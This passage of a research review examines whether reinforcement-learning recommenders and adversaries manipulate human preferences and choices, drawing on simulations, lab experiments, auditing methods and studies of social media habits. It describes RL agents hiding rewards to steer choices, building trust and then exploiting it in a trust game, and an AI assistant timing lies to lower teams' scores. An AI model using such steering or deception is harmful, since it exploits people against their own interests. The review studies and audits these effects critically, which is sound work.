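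| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but judged by their earlier preferences, users would have slightly disliked what they ended up choosing. On the sum of the three measures, the RL recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. Those percentages depend on weighting the three measures equally.

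In Carroll and colleagues' table, engagement with the penalty is 30% lower than with ordinary RL and 8% lower than with the myopic system. They call the reduction slight, but companies that celebrate gains of half a percent would probably disagree.

The best recommender in the table also plans ahead. A myopic system with the same penalty scored only 12.90. Planning made the results worse when the reward ignored changes in preferences and better when it accounted for them, so the problem was more the reward than the planning.

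The log-based method ranked the recommenders in the right order, but its estimates were too favourable. It estimated unpenalised RL's score at 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. A company that relied on it would have known which system shifted users more but underestimated the problem.

However, choosing a better reward is difficult. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematics of RL to people whose goals the system can change. It compares eight reasonable definitions of what the system should aim for. Each one either permits some undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

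### How much depends on the simulated users?

In all these simulations, the recommender can change users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

A system has less to gain from influencing users whose tastes are hard to change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) includes a parameter for how strongly users hold on to their initial tastes. As it increases, policies that account for users' changing tastes perform worse because they have less ability to influence those tastes.

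Users may also resist by consuming less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose opinion starts at −1 and who keeps getting content at +1. The opinion drifts furthest if the person consumes everything. If the person steadily consumes less, the opinion returns to −1, but the person eventually gets nothing from the platform. If the person cuts back when the drift passes a chosen limit, the opinion stays close to −1 and the person keeps using the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that earlier work assumed users passively absorb whatever they see.

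If people notice that a feed is changing them and use it less as a result, then changing them is a poor long-term strategy for a recommender rewarded for return visits, much as Adam Mosseri argued. His argument doesn't apply if the change is too slow for people to notice.

A real system may also get too weak a signal to learn to change its users. In the two-item example, Mara's click rate jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 after exactly three showings, which any learner could detect. Return visits give a much weaker signal, so Wang and colleagues at Pinterest instead reward earlier signs that a user will return.

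The number of possible strategies also makes it harder for a system to learn how to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender chose among three sources. A service with 25 million videos has about 600 trillion ordered pairs of them, so no company could test whether each video makes people more receptive to each of the others. But a model can learn about broad categories. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in click rate from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 showings in each group, which is very few for an app with hundreds of millions of users. So noise makes it harder to learn elaborate sequences tailored to one person than to learn a crude effect that works on many.

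YouTube's use of the REINFORCE algorithm is the best-known live case, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* examines where its gains came from. Correcting for the bias in old logs nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks. Also correcting for users seeing several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. YouTube's researchers did not isolate any gain from recommendations changing users over time. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change users may well have been present, but nobody has shown that the system pursued it.

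### Preferences can shift without any planning

None of these doubts clears simpler recommenders. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences as an arrow p and an item as an arrow q, both of length 1. The person's liking for the item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After the person consumes the item, the new preferences point in the direction of

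p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, and the stronger their reaction, the further they move.

Suppose Mara's liking for cooking videos is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the feed shows her nothing else, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten videos and 0.97 after twenty. The same would have happened with travel videos if the feed had started with those. In this model, a recommender can maximise engagement just by finding something the user mildly likes and repeating it. It doesn't have to plan or learn much about the user, and high engagement is little evidence of whether she has ended up with the tastes she would have wanted.

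Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose that the recommender instead aim to please people without changing their preferences. If the catalogue is varied enough, it can choose a mix of items that keeps a person's preferences roughly the same.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an even simpler case. Each user's interest in a topic is a number between 0 and 1, and the feed shows more of the topic to users who are more interested in it. Users who start above 0.5 drift towards 1, and those who start below it drift towards 0. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 therefore end up at opposite extremes, although the feed responds only to their current interest.

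These results weaken the case that the harm is specific to RL. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, too, the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the RL recommender, but not as far.

Researchers have begun to simulate users from real records instead of hand-written rules. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a simulation called RecLoop from Amazon shopping histories. A language model plays each of 5,000 customers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. Each simulated customer starts with a profile drawn from a real customer's history, picks one item from every list it gets, and periodically revises its profile based on its choices. Every recommender in the comparison predicts the next item a customer will choose, and the researchers retrained each one on the new choices over 15 cycles.

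A feedback loop can form in this setup without any reward for long-term engagement. Yang and colleagues found that older recommenders, which score items one by one, narrowed what each simulated customer saw more than generative recommenders, which include Kuaishou's OneRec. Larger generative models kept more variety. A recommender's architecture can therefore affect how quickly a feed narrows, even when the system doesn't optimize for long-term engagement. But the simulated customers had to choose something from every list and could not leave, and narrower recommendations don't show that a customer's tastes have narrowed.

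*SimUSER* (2025) tested more directly whether recommendations change taste. A recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, the users tended to rate films in those genres higher and very different films lower. This matches the "exposure effect" in psychology, in which people come to like what they see often. However, the language models simulating the users were presumably trained on text about this effect, so they may be reproducing it rather than independently confirming it. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (October 2026) still treats the realism of such simulations as an open question. Its simulated users have no memory of earlier posts.

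### When repetition leads to boredom

The models so far mostly assume that exposure increases liking. It can also do the opposite, as when people tire of a favourite song they have heard too often. Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom creates a negative feedback loop, which makes people want less of what they have just had.

Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, combines the two effects in a model he describes in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In the model, enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls. His example is a streaming service that tests early hip-hop on disco listeners in 1978. They don't like it right away, so the service stops promoting it before they can acquire the taste, and keeps playing them disco until they tire of it.

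This is the two-item example again, with disco as A and hip-hop as B. Here the planner that shows B helps the listener by changing their taste, while the myopic recommender harms them. The same numbers illustrate both Russell's worry and Knight's complaint, because the two cases differ in whether the listener would be glad of the change.

The problem in Knight's model has two causes. First, A/B tests last only weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. Second, a platform may assume that engagement depends only on the music, when its own past recommendations also influenced it. Its forecasts can then be almost perfect as long as it keeps behaving in the same way, even if listeners would be happier with something else. Some prediction error can help, because the platform then recommends overplayed music less and unfamiliar music more, but too much error makes the recommendations useless.

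An RL system whose users get bored can learn to vary what it shows. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) tests recommenders in a simulator built on Kuaishou data. Each simulated session allows up to 20 interactions, and the limit drops by one whenever the recommender repeats a category in consecutive lists. A planner in this simulator gains by offering variety, as Kasirzadeh and Evans' planner gained by polarising users. Both outcomes follow largely from how the researchers programmed the simulated users to respond.

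Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to estimate that rule from behaviour. They used about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app, and a second dataset of 1,411 Kuaishou users. Their model says that the value of watching a video is

aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is a measure of how long the person watches it and T is a measure of earlier watching in the same session. A positive w means that earlier watching makes the current video more rewarding, which economists treat as the mark of an addictive good.

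The estimated w was positive in both datasets. The value of watching rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 in the other before fatigue set in. The pattern was almost absent on a shopping site. A language model trained to imitate the video users was then given the same videos in a more varied order. The simulated peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w turned negative.

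Of these simulations, this one comes closest to real viewing, but "addiction" is a strong word for what it measures. Xu and colleagues cannot observe how much people value a video, so they estimate it by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video the person watched. Watch time therefore appears on both sides of their equation. A person with a free evening might watch many videos and finish most of them, which could produce a positive w without any addiction. The test of varied feeds has a further weakness, because they used their addiction model both to train the simulated users and to judge the result.

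Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators and platforms could use the simulator to protect teenagers. They add that a company could use it to find the point at which adult viewers tire and schedule content to keep them just short of it.

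## Can a reinforcement learner steer people's choices in the laboratory?

Simulated users change however researchers have programmed them to, whereas laboratory experiments use real people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the best-known of these experiments. It tested whether an RL system could learn, without being given a theory of human psychology, to push people towards choices that someone else had picked.

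The researchers first recorded people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. They then fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice. An RL agent, called the adversary, trained on this "learner model" until it could steer the model's choices. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new people.

RL needs far more practice than volunteers could supply, so the researchers used the learner model to simulate people's choices during training. For the first task, they trained candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 steps and tested each in 2,000 simulated sessions. In the real session, the learner model updated its summary of the person's history with each actual choice, and the adversary used that summary to select its next action.

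### Hiding half the rewards

In the first task, a person clicks one of two squares on each of 100 rounds and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each click, the adversary sets whether each square will pay. It earns a point whenever the person picks a target square that the researchers chose in advance. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't put all the rewards on the target.

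The researchers trained the learner model on the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The people in the test chose the target on 70% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected if they had favoured neither square. The adversary did better against the learner model, which chose the target on 76.4% of rounds. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to differences between the two groups of people.

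The adversary got round the 25-reward rule by keeping people from finding many of the other square's rewards. People see only the result for the square they click. Suppose someone picks the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If the other square's 25 rewards fell at random, they would find seven or eight of them. If the rewards all fell on rounds when they clicked the target, they would find none and reasonably conclude that the other square was worthless.

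To do this, the adversary has to predict the next click. In simulated sessions, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the learner model was choosing the target consistently, the adversary used up the other square's rewards by placing them there when the model would not see them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. If the model switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after each of these visits, when the player was back on the target.

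The steering must have worked through the way people respond to rewards rather than by finding each person's interests, because the squares had no content for anyone to like. This is direct evidence that an RL system can learn patterns in how people respond and use them, as the second step in the argument against recommenders requires.

The adversary's tactics also depended on whose choices it had trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, the simple RL method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. This adversary drew Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but drew the model of human choices there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human choices drew Q-learners to the target 55.2% of the time.

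### Timing mistakes and building trust

In the second experiment, people saw a shape on each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and not press it for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape made up 10% of trials, and the adversary could choose only when it appeared. The researchers fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order.

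The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Both groups exclude anyone who made 32 errors or more. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make errors, but it didn't put them all at the end, where people would have needed to stay alert for only a short stretch.

This adversary produced the 23% rise in errors even though it used the same policy for everyone and had no information about the person it was facing.

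The third experiment was a ten-round trust game in which the adversary played the trustee. In each round, a person receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The researchers fitted the learner model to data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. These people generally sent more after a generous repayment.

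One version of the adversary was rewarded for what it kept, and against 209 people it earned significantly more than the random trustee. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little early on, it might return as much as 75% to encourage them to send more.

The researchers rewarded another version for fairness. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. If a person sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves both players with 20. But if the person sends only 4, they keep 16 and the trustee gets 12, so no repayment can make their earnings equal. The adversary therefore had to encourage larger investments to equalise earnings. It too made high repayments early, and then repaid in proportion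 to what people sent. In games with 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

Both versions planned ahead and built trust, so the difference in how they treated people came from the reward. The trust game is also relevant to Adam Mosseri's argument that a company loses in the long run by treating its users badly, because the selfish adversary planned ahead and still gained by being generous first and stingy later. But the game had a fixed end and people couldn't take their money to another trustee, whereas a feed's users can leave at any time.

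### A competition to steer people

The two-square task came from the Choice Engineering Competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* as a test of whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Researchers submitted ways of placing the 25 rewards on each side, and the organisers tried them on 3,521 people, who made 100 choices each.

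The competition had two tracks. In the static track, an entrant fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, a program could place each reward based on the person's earlier choices.

Dan and Loewenstein had first run simulations with a Q-learner in place of the person. An intuitive schedule, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's at the end, produced a 55% preference for the target. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning produced 64%, and a neural network that adapted to each choice produced 70%. Those two figures fell to 53% and 52% when the methods were optimised for the wrong model of the chooser. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries failed in much the same way when they were mismatched to the chooser.

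The results appeared in 2025 in two papers with what seem to be different winners. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that using quantitative models was the most successful approach. The winning schedule was based on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration), a model that combines several tendencies in how people choose. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), this schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their algorithm, RaCaS, which they designed from a psychological hunch, beat every other entry with a 69.8% preference for the target.

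The papers most likely describe different tracks, which the organisers had said they would judge separately. RaCaS adapted to each person, so it belonged to the dynamic track. Its two versions averaged 70.4% and 69.2%, and the first beat the best fixed schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points. CATIE's win would then be among fixed schedules.

Even there, the winner may have only slightly outperformed intuition. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on rules of thumb, such as the idea that people rarely switch straight after a reward. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the contest, the best of these reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner. Hebrew University's claim may still hold for the intuitive entries as a group.

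The competition doesn't show whether models or intuition work better, because the strongest intuitive entry could adapt, while the winning model-based schedule apparently could not. In the organisers' simulations, an adaptive schedule scored six points higher than a fixed one based on the same model. RaCaS led the fixed schedules by about the same margin.

Comparing RaCaS with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is more relevant to the charge against RL. On the same task, RaCaS, a set of hand-written rules, reached 69.8%, and the adversary, a trained RL agent, reached 70%. They were tested on different people at different times, so the results don't show which was better. But RL was evidently not necessary for steering this strong. Its advantage was that it found its tactics without relying on a designer's intuition, and the same method could also be used for tasks with shapes and for trust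 games.

### Why people followed the pattern

Shani-Narkiss's team got the idea for RaCaS from colleagues who tried out its earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team therefore gave people a pattern to find. In the first 11 rounds, every second click on the target earned a reward. The gaps between rewards then lengthened until only every fifth click earned one, between rounds 41 and 60, and shortened again towards the end. If someone tried the other square, the pattern paused until they went back to the target. The algorithm mostly placed the other square's rewards on rounds when the target would also be rewarded, or held them until the final rounds.

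This is nearly the reverse of the slot machine in Tristan Harris's account of social media, which holds people with rewards they can't predict. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regularity is attractive in itself, but their experiment can't establish that because it had no comparison schedule with the same number of early rewards at irregular intervals. At the start only the target gave rewards, so someone who cared only about money would also have come to choose it more often. Once people had stopped checking the other square, they didn't see its rewards, so it seemed worse than it was. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that predictability, a sense of control, risk aversion or plain reinforcement might each explain the result.

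Following the pattern cost people about three cents. Under RaCaS they collected about 25 rewards on average, no better than clicking at random. Participants who divided their clicks fairly evenly collected 28, while the rest collected 24.6, partly because the even clickers were more willing to explore near the end, when the other square's leftover rewards came out. The participants were trying to earn as much as they could, so the steering left them worse off by their own standard.

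### Learning influence from records of ordinary behaviour

Recommenders learn mostly from logs of past user behavior. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested whether an RL agent could learn to influence people from logs alone. They recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, and trained an agent only on the recordings. The agent then played with ten people.

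In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter beside the partner and go for more ingredients. In one game the researchers illustrate, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The agent had combined two behaviors from the recordings, in which some players put plates down by mistake and others picked up plates that lay nearby. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy on purpose.

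In another kitchen, soups made only from tomatoes were worth more. A second agent, which also estimated its partner's current strategy, blocked the way to the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes. This agent did no better than simpler ones when the researchers replaced the human with a program that always fetched onions, so its advantage with people came from changing what they did.

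The influence was helpful, at least by the game's scoring. But the result weakens one possible defence of recommenders, that a system can't learn to influence people if its training data contain no examples of successful influence. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability, given the wrong objective, wastes people's time on social media. The game's kitchens were far simpler than a social media feed, with six possible actions at each step.

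In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to ordinary conversation. They gave 25 teams of three students an AI assistant for a 25-question trivia game. After each discussion, players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. After that, an RL policy determined when it lied. When it lied, it supported a wrong answer from the player with the best record so far.

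Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams whose assistant relied on a neural network fitted to earlier players. In the 12 teams whose assistant used a model from the psychology of trust, the fall was not significant. Players learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lowered their scores. The experiment doesn't show how much the strategic timing of the lies added, because it had no comparison with an assistant that simply made more mistakes, which would also have lowered scores.

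### How an auditor might detect steering

In the two-square task, anyone with access to the reward schedule can check quite easily whether it depends on people's choices. If it doesn't, someone who clicks the other square on 30% of rounds should find roughly 30% of its rewards. A much lower share suggests that the schedule placed rewards there on rounds when the person was unlikely to click it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues calculated the share that people found on each side, and under RaCaS it was consistently low for the other square.

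*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside auditors who have only a record of what people did. The method fits a very small neural network with four memory units to behaviour in the two-square and shape tasks. It then uses the network to work out where a person's choices would settle if the same thing kept happening, for example if clicks on one square kept going unrewarded.

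This resting point moved from −0.24 on a log-odds scale in ordinary play, a slight lean in one direction, to +1.11 under an RL adversary, a clear lean in the opposite direction. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's log and flag anyone whose resting point has moved outside the normal range.

They also found that a person's resting point before any steering predicted how far they would yield to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The people who resisted, about 36%, had started out almost indifferent between the options. An auditor could use this calculation to find people at risk, but a company could also use it to find the people who are easiest to steer.

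George and colleagues call their framework deployable, but their evidence comes from two laboratory tasks in which the researchers knew who had been steered. On a feed, the normal range would be hard to establish because nearly everyone's behaviour already reflects some ranking system. A person's habits may also drift because of a new job or hobby. The simpler check fails because nobody has a list of the videos Mara would have enjoyed but the feed never showed her.

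### How far the results carry to feeds

The experiments with squares and shapes lasted one short session, and participants earned 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the two-square task. With so little at stake, they might keep clicking without thinking much about the alternatives. People may be more careful when spending an evening of their own time on a feed, or less careful because few people open a feed with a goal as clear as collecting smiley faces.

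The adversary also had an easier goal than a recommender does. In the two-square task, it only had to induce a single target choice, and it earned a point immediately when it succeeded. A recommender rewarded for engagement has to deal with millions of items and a user whose most important option is to close the app, which was not a choice in any of these tasks.

The adversary also decided whether each click would be rewarded, whereas a feed can only predict whether Mara will enjoy a clip. Kuaishou's RLUR, with its eight weights, has far less control over each reward than the adversary had. But a feed doesn't have to give every option an equal number of rewards. If a platform wants people to watch one kind of video, it can show more of it. The 70% figure therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what a feed could do.

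Laboratory effects on choice often shrink outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the effect of RaCaS at 1.16 standard deviations. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how people encounter a choice, which found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They think RaCaS might weaken in real settings, but that better tuning could strengthen it.

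Nobody appears to have repeated Dezfouli and colleagues' three experiments directly. The closest replication is RaCaS, which produced almost the same bias on the same task by a different method, and its two versions gave similar results. There also does not seem to be a published test of an RL adversary on a working feed, or even on a mock feed where people could stop whenever they liked.

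## Do people form habits around feeds in the way that rewards form habits?

The laboratory experiments lasted a single session, but people open the same feed several times a day for years, long enough for rewards to form habits. The comparison between feeds and slot machines conflates three psychological mechanisms that each predict different behavior.

### What each mechanism predicts

The simplest mechanism is learning from reward. People and animals repeat actions that are rewarded, and they act faster when the reward is larger. If Mara's photos start getting more likes, she should post the next one sooner, and if they start getting fewer, she should wait longer.

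Unpredictable rewards should also make people keep going for longer after the rewards stop. On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward arrives after an unpredictable number of actions, as on a slot machine. Suppose each clip in Mara's feed has a one-in-five chance of delighting her. Any ten clips in a row will all be dull about 11% of the time, so she can't infer much from such a run about whether the feed has got worse. If every fifth clip were reliably good, she would know after five dull clips in a row that something had changed.

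Some unpredictable rewards instead follow a variable-interval schedule, where a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time, however often the person tries. Checking for a friend's reply is closer to this schedule, because checking twice as often doesn't produce twice as many replies.

Habits depend on cues. Once someone has repeated an action often enough, a cue such as sitting on the sofa after dinner or hearing a phone buzz can be enough to trigger it, even when the reward is no longer worth much to them or they have decided to do something else.

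| Mechanism | When rewards become scarcer | When rewards stop | When the setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | Use slows | Use fades fairly soon | Use stays the same if the rewards do |
| Unpredictable reward | Use slows gradually | Use continues through long dull stretches | Use stays the same if the rewards do |
| Habit | Use barely changes | Use continues while the cue is there | Use drops even if the rewards don't |

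Heavy use alone doesn't show whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a reward. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, let mice press a lever to stimulate part of their own prefrontal cortex with light. Half of the mice pressed it at least 1,180 times in a 30-minute session, which looks compulsive. But when the researchers made the other lever the working one, the mice switched to it within the session, so they were pursuing the reward and not repeating a fixed habit. The mice also pressed much less when each reward took two or four presses, so spacing rewards out doesn't automatically hold an animal's interest.

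### Likes and the timing of posts

The largest test of reward learning on social media concerns posting. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. Roughly half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

Their model comes from research on how fast animals press levers. Posting takes effort, especially in quick succession, but waiting also has a cost, because a person who isn't posting is missing likes. Let τ be the gap between posts, C the effort and R̄ the average rate of reward. In a simple version of the theory, the two costs are C/τ and R̄τ, and their sum is smallest when

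τ = √(C/R̄)

Someone whose rate of likes quadruples should therefore halve the gap between posts.

People did post sooner when likes were plentiful. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% shorter, or roughly eight hours, when a user's estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. Each 1% rise in that rate went with a 0.34% shorter gap, compared with the 0.5% predicted by the square-root rule. The gap was also 18% shorter at high rates on the gardening forum, 16% shorter for women's fashion and 8% shorter for men's. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model with learning fitted better than one in which each person posts at a constant average pace.

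These records can't fully establish whether likes lead people to post more. Someone who takes up photography may post more often and also get more likes because their pictures improve. A platform's algorithm might show frequent posters' posts to more people, which would bring them more likes.

In an experiment by Lindström and colleagues, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session on a mock social network, where the likes seemed to come from other participants. Halfway through, the researchers switched each person from 0–9 likes per post to 10–19, or the other way round. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes (p = 0.013). Those who reported having more Instagram followers responded less to the change in likes.

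Likes affect how often people post, although the effect in the experiment was modest. This doesn't show that anyone posted more than they wanted to, since people also choose to work more hours when the pay is better. Lindström and colleagues write that their data are not direct evidence on whether heavy use is addictive.

The recommender plays an indirect part in this, because other people give the likes but the recommender determines how many of them see a post. A system that rationed visibility to keep people posting could use this kind of learning, though nothing in the data shows a platform doing so.

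### Reward and habit together

Comparing a learning model only with a constant pace of posting is a weak test. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on 684,943 posts by 2,696 users of Twitter (now X). They developed the analysis on 1,138 of the users, registered it publicly, and then repeated it on the other 1,558.

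The best models combined reward learning with habit. The habit part predicts that a person will keep to roughly the pace of their recent posts, however many likes they get. The reward part predicts a shorter gap between posts when likes are plentiful. A weight, which differs from person to person, sets how much each part counts. Suppose Mara usually posts every two days, but reward learning alone predicts that she will post again one day after a popular photo. If her habit weight is 0.75, the model predicts an average gap of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 days.

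Turner and colleagues also looked for a sign of learning that habit alone could not produce. When a post got more likes than its author's recent posts, the next one tended to come sooner. This effect was −0.031 among real users, compared with −0.050 among simulated users who learned only from reward and −0.011 among those who combined reward and habit. Simulated users without reward learning showed no effect. The combined model fitted best overall, but it probably understates how much people respond to likes.

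More frequent posters had higher habit weights, as the researchers had predicted. But posting frequency accounted for only about 1% of the differences between people in habit weight, and about 6% of the differences in a second sign of habit, how far back a person's steady posting pace stretched. Older users and men relied slightly more on habit, while younger users and women responded more to likes. Happiness, measured by a 24-item questionnaire, had no significant relation to any of this.

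"Habit" here means posting at a steady pace. The data don't record cues, so a journalist who tweets a column every Friday because the job requires it could look habitual. The users had also volunteered through a website about happiness, and their posts date from 2011 to 2020. Turner and colleagues cite earlier research that comes closer to testing cues. In that research, frequent posters described their use as more habitual and responded less to changes in reward, and changes of context disrupted their posting.

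Turner and colleagues suggest that if a person's use is mostly habitual, changing the interface may have more effect than changing the rewards. That would be a reason to change notifications and autoplay before the ranking. But both of these large studies measure posting, and most concern about feeds is about scrolling. The Twitter team say their model could in principle describe scrolling too, with the content of the feed as the reward.

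### Is a feed a variable-ratio schedule?

No one appears to have shown that a working feed delivers rewards on a variable-ratio schedule, or that such a schedule causes people to use the feed more. Turner and colleagues assume a ratio schedule to keep their model simple, but say the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly because the likes on a post may depend on how long the person waited. Lindström and colleagues' main prediction is the same for ratio and interval schedules, so its success doesn't favour either.

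The meme experiment varied the average number of likes per post, from 4.5 in the low setting to 14.5 in the high one, but kept the spread around the average the same, so it didn't test unpredictability. Relative to the average, likes were less predictable in the low setting, where about one post in ten got none, and people posted more slowly there. This doesn't support the slot-machine account, but it doesn't refute it either, because the rewards in that setting were also much smaller.

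A direct test would show two groups feeds with the same number of good clips and measure how long people kept watching. The good clips would be evenly spaced for one group and irregularly spaced for the other. The test would also need to measure which clips each person found rewarding, because watch time is only a rough measure of that. In the RaCaS experiment, people followed a regular pattern of rewards, which is a reason not to assume that irregular spacing would keep people watching longer.

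DW reported on a review by researchers at Germany's University of Bayreuth, covering 42 studies with nearly 30,000 participants. The researchers name personalisation and unpredictability among the features that short-video platforms share, but the lead author considers the evidence insufficient.

Personalisation also reduces unpredictability. As a recommender gets better at predicting what Mara likes, more of the clips will be good and the feed will look less like a slot machine. A perfect recommender would reward every swipe. An RL system might learn to hold back some good clips if that kept her watching longer, but an engagement-prediction ranker would not, since it always puts the most promising clip first. The comparison with gambling therefore suits a feed of friends' posts in date order better than it suits a very accurate recommender.

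### A model of a single evening

The model that Xu and colleagues fitted to short-video viewing, in which earlier watching makes the next video more rewarding, is about scrolling. It comes from an economic theory in which past use builds up a stock that fades over time. If S is the stock, C is current use and δ is the rate of fading, the next period's stock is

(1 − δ)S + C

In this theory, a rational person takes the stock into account when deciding how much to use, so "addiction" doesn't imply that the person is making a mistake or would reject their use on reflection.

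In the fitted version, the stock also reflects very little past viewing. Xu and colleagues reset it to zero at the start of each session, and a new session begins after any break of more than an hour. They set the rate of fading at 0.9, so each further video in the sum counts a tenth as much as the one before it. If the watch times are similar, about 90% of the stock comes from a single video. Their finding is thus closer to momentum within a sitting, which people could also show while reading a good novel, than to a habit built up over months.

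### What brain scans add

In 2021, Su, Zhou and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 TikTok users, whose average age was about 24, while they watched clips they had not seen before. According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, some clips came from recommendations on each person's own account and others from recommendations for new users.

The personalised clips produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, regions that are active when people daydream or think about themselves. Activity also rose in the ventral tegmental area, which produces dopamine and is involved in motivation. This is one of the few experiments to vary the recommender's choices while keeping the interface the same, so it is evidence that personalisation itself makes a difference.

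But people presumably liked the personalised clips more. Yang and colleagues, whose team included Su, also scanned people watching personalised TikTok clips and a control set, and 91% of the participants preferred the personalised ones. The same reward regions respond to food and money, and both defenders and critics of recommenders would expect them to respond to a better-chosen clip. A scan showing that response can't show whether a viewer wanted to stop. A second paper by Su's team reports changes in the connections between brain networks, but it used the same 30 people, so it isn't an independent replication.

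A later brain-scan study, described in Setionago (2026), *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*, suggests that regions that help with self-control and monitoring become less active for a while when people watch short videos they like. "Shuts down" in the headline is a much stronger claim. Being absorbed in any enjoyable film might have a similar effect, so it would be useful to compare short videos with other things people like to watch.

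*Association between usage intensity of short video platforms and altered brain function* (2026) compares the resting brains of 55 adults, grouped by how much short video they said they watched. Watching the videos might have caused any differences between the groups, or people whose brains already differed might watch more.

### Relevant recommendations that people regret

*Quantifying the Engagement Trap* (Lex et al., 2026) bears most directly on whether viewers endorse their own use of feeds. It surveyed 302 people with and without attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which can impair impulse control and time management. Participants were recruited through Prolific, an online research platform.

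Both groups found their short-video recommendations relevant, but participants with ADHD reported significantly more "time blindness" (losing track of how long they had been scrolling), as well as more regret and emotional distress. idw's *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026), a press release from the university, describes the "engagement trap" as a state in which people find the videos highly relevant and have great difficulty stopping.

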